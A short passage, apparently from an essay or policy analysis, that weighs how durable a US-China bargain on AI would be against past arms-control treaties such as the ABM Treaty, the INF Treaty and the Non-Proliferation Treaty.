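The bargain between the United States and China does best on the first two tests, which matter most for slowing the race, but it is weak on durability. The United States withdrew from its 1972 missile defence treaty with Moscow in 2002, and from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Trump and Xi's understandings on AI are even easier to abandon, because no legislature has approved them.

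The nuclear and ozone treaties that nearly every country has joined have lasted much longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its main founders, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Such treaties may last partly because they restrict the strongest states less than limits on those states' own weapons do. But they also have permanent staff and many members with a stake in them, so they do not depend on two leaders staying on good terms.

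A two-power bargain on AI would have to gain members far faster than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. That treaty took almost five years to go from first drafts in 1965 to entry into force in 1970, and France and China did not join until 1992. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States and China would have about two years before another developer caught up.
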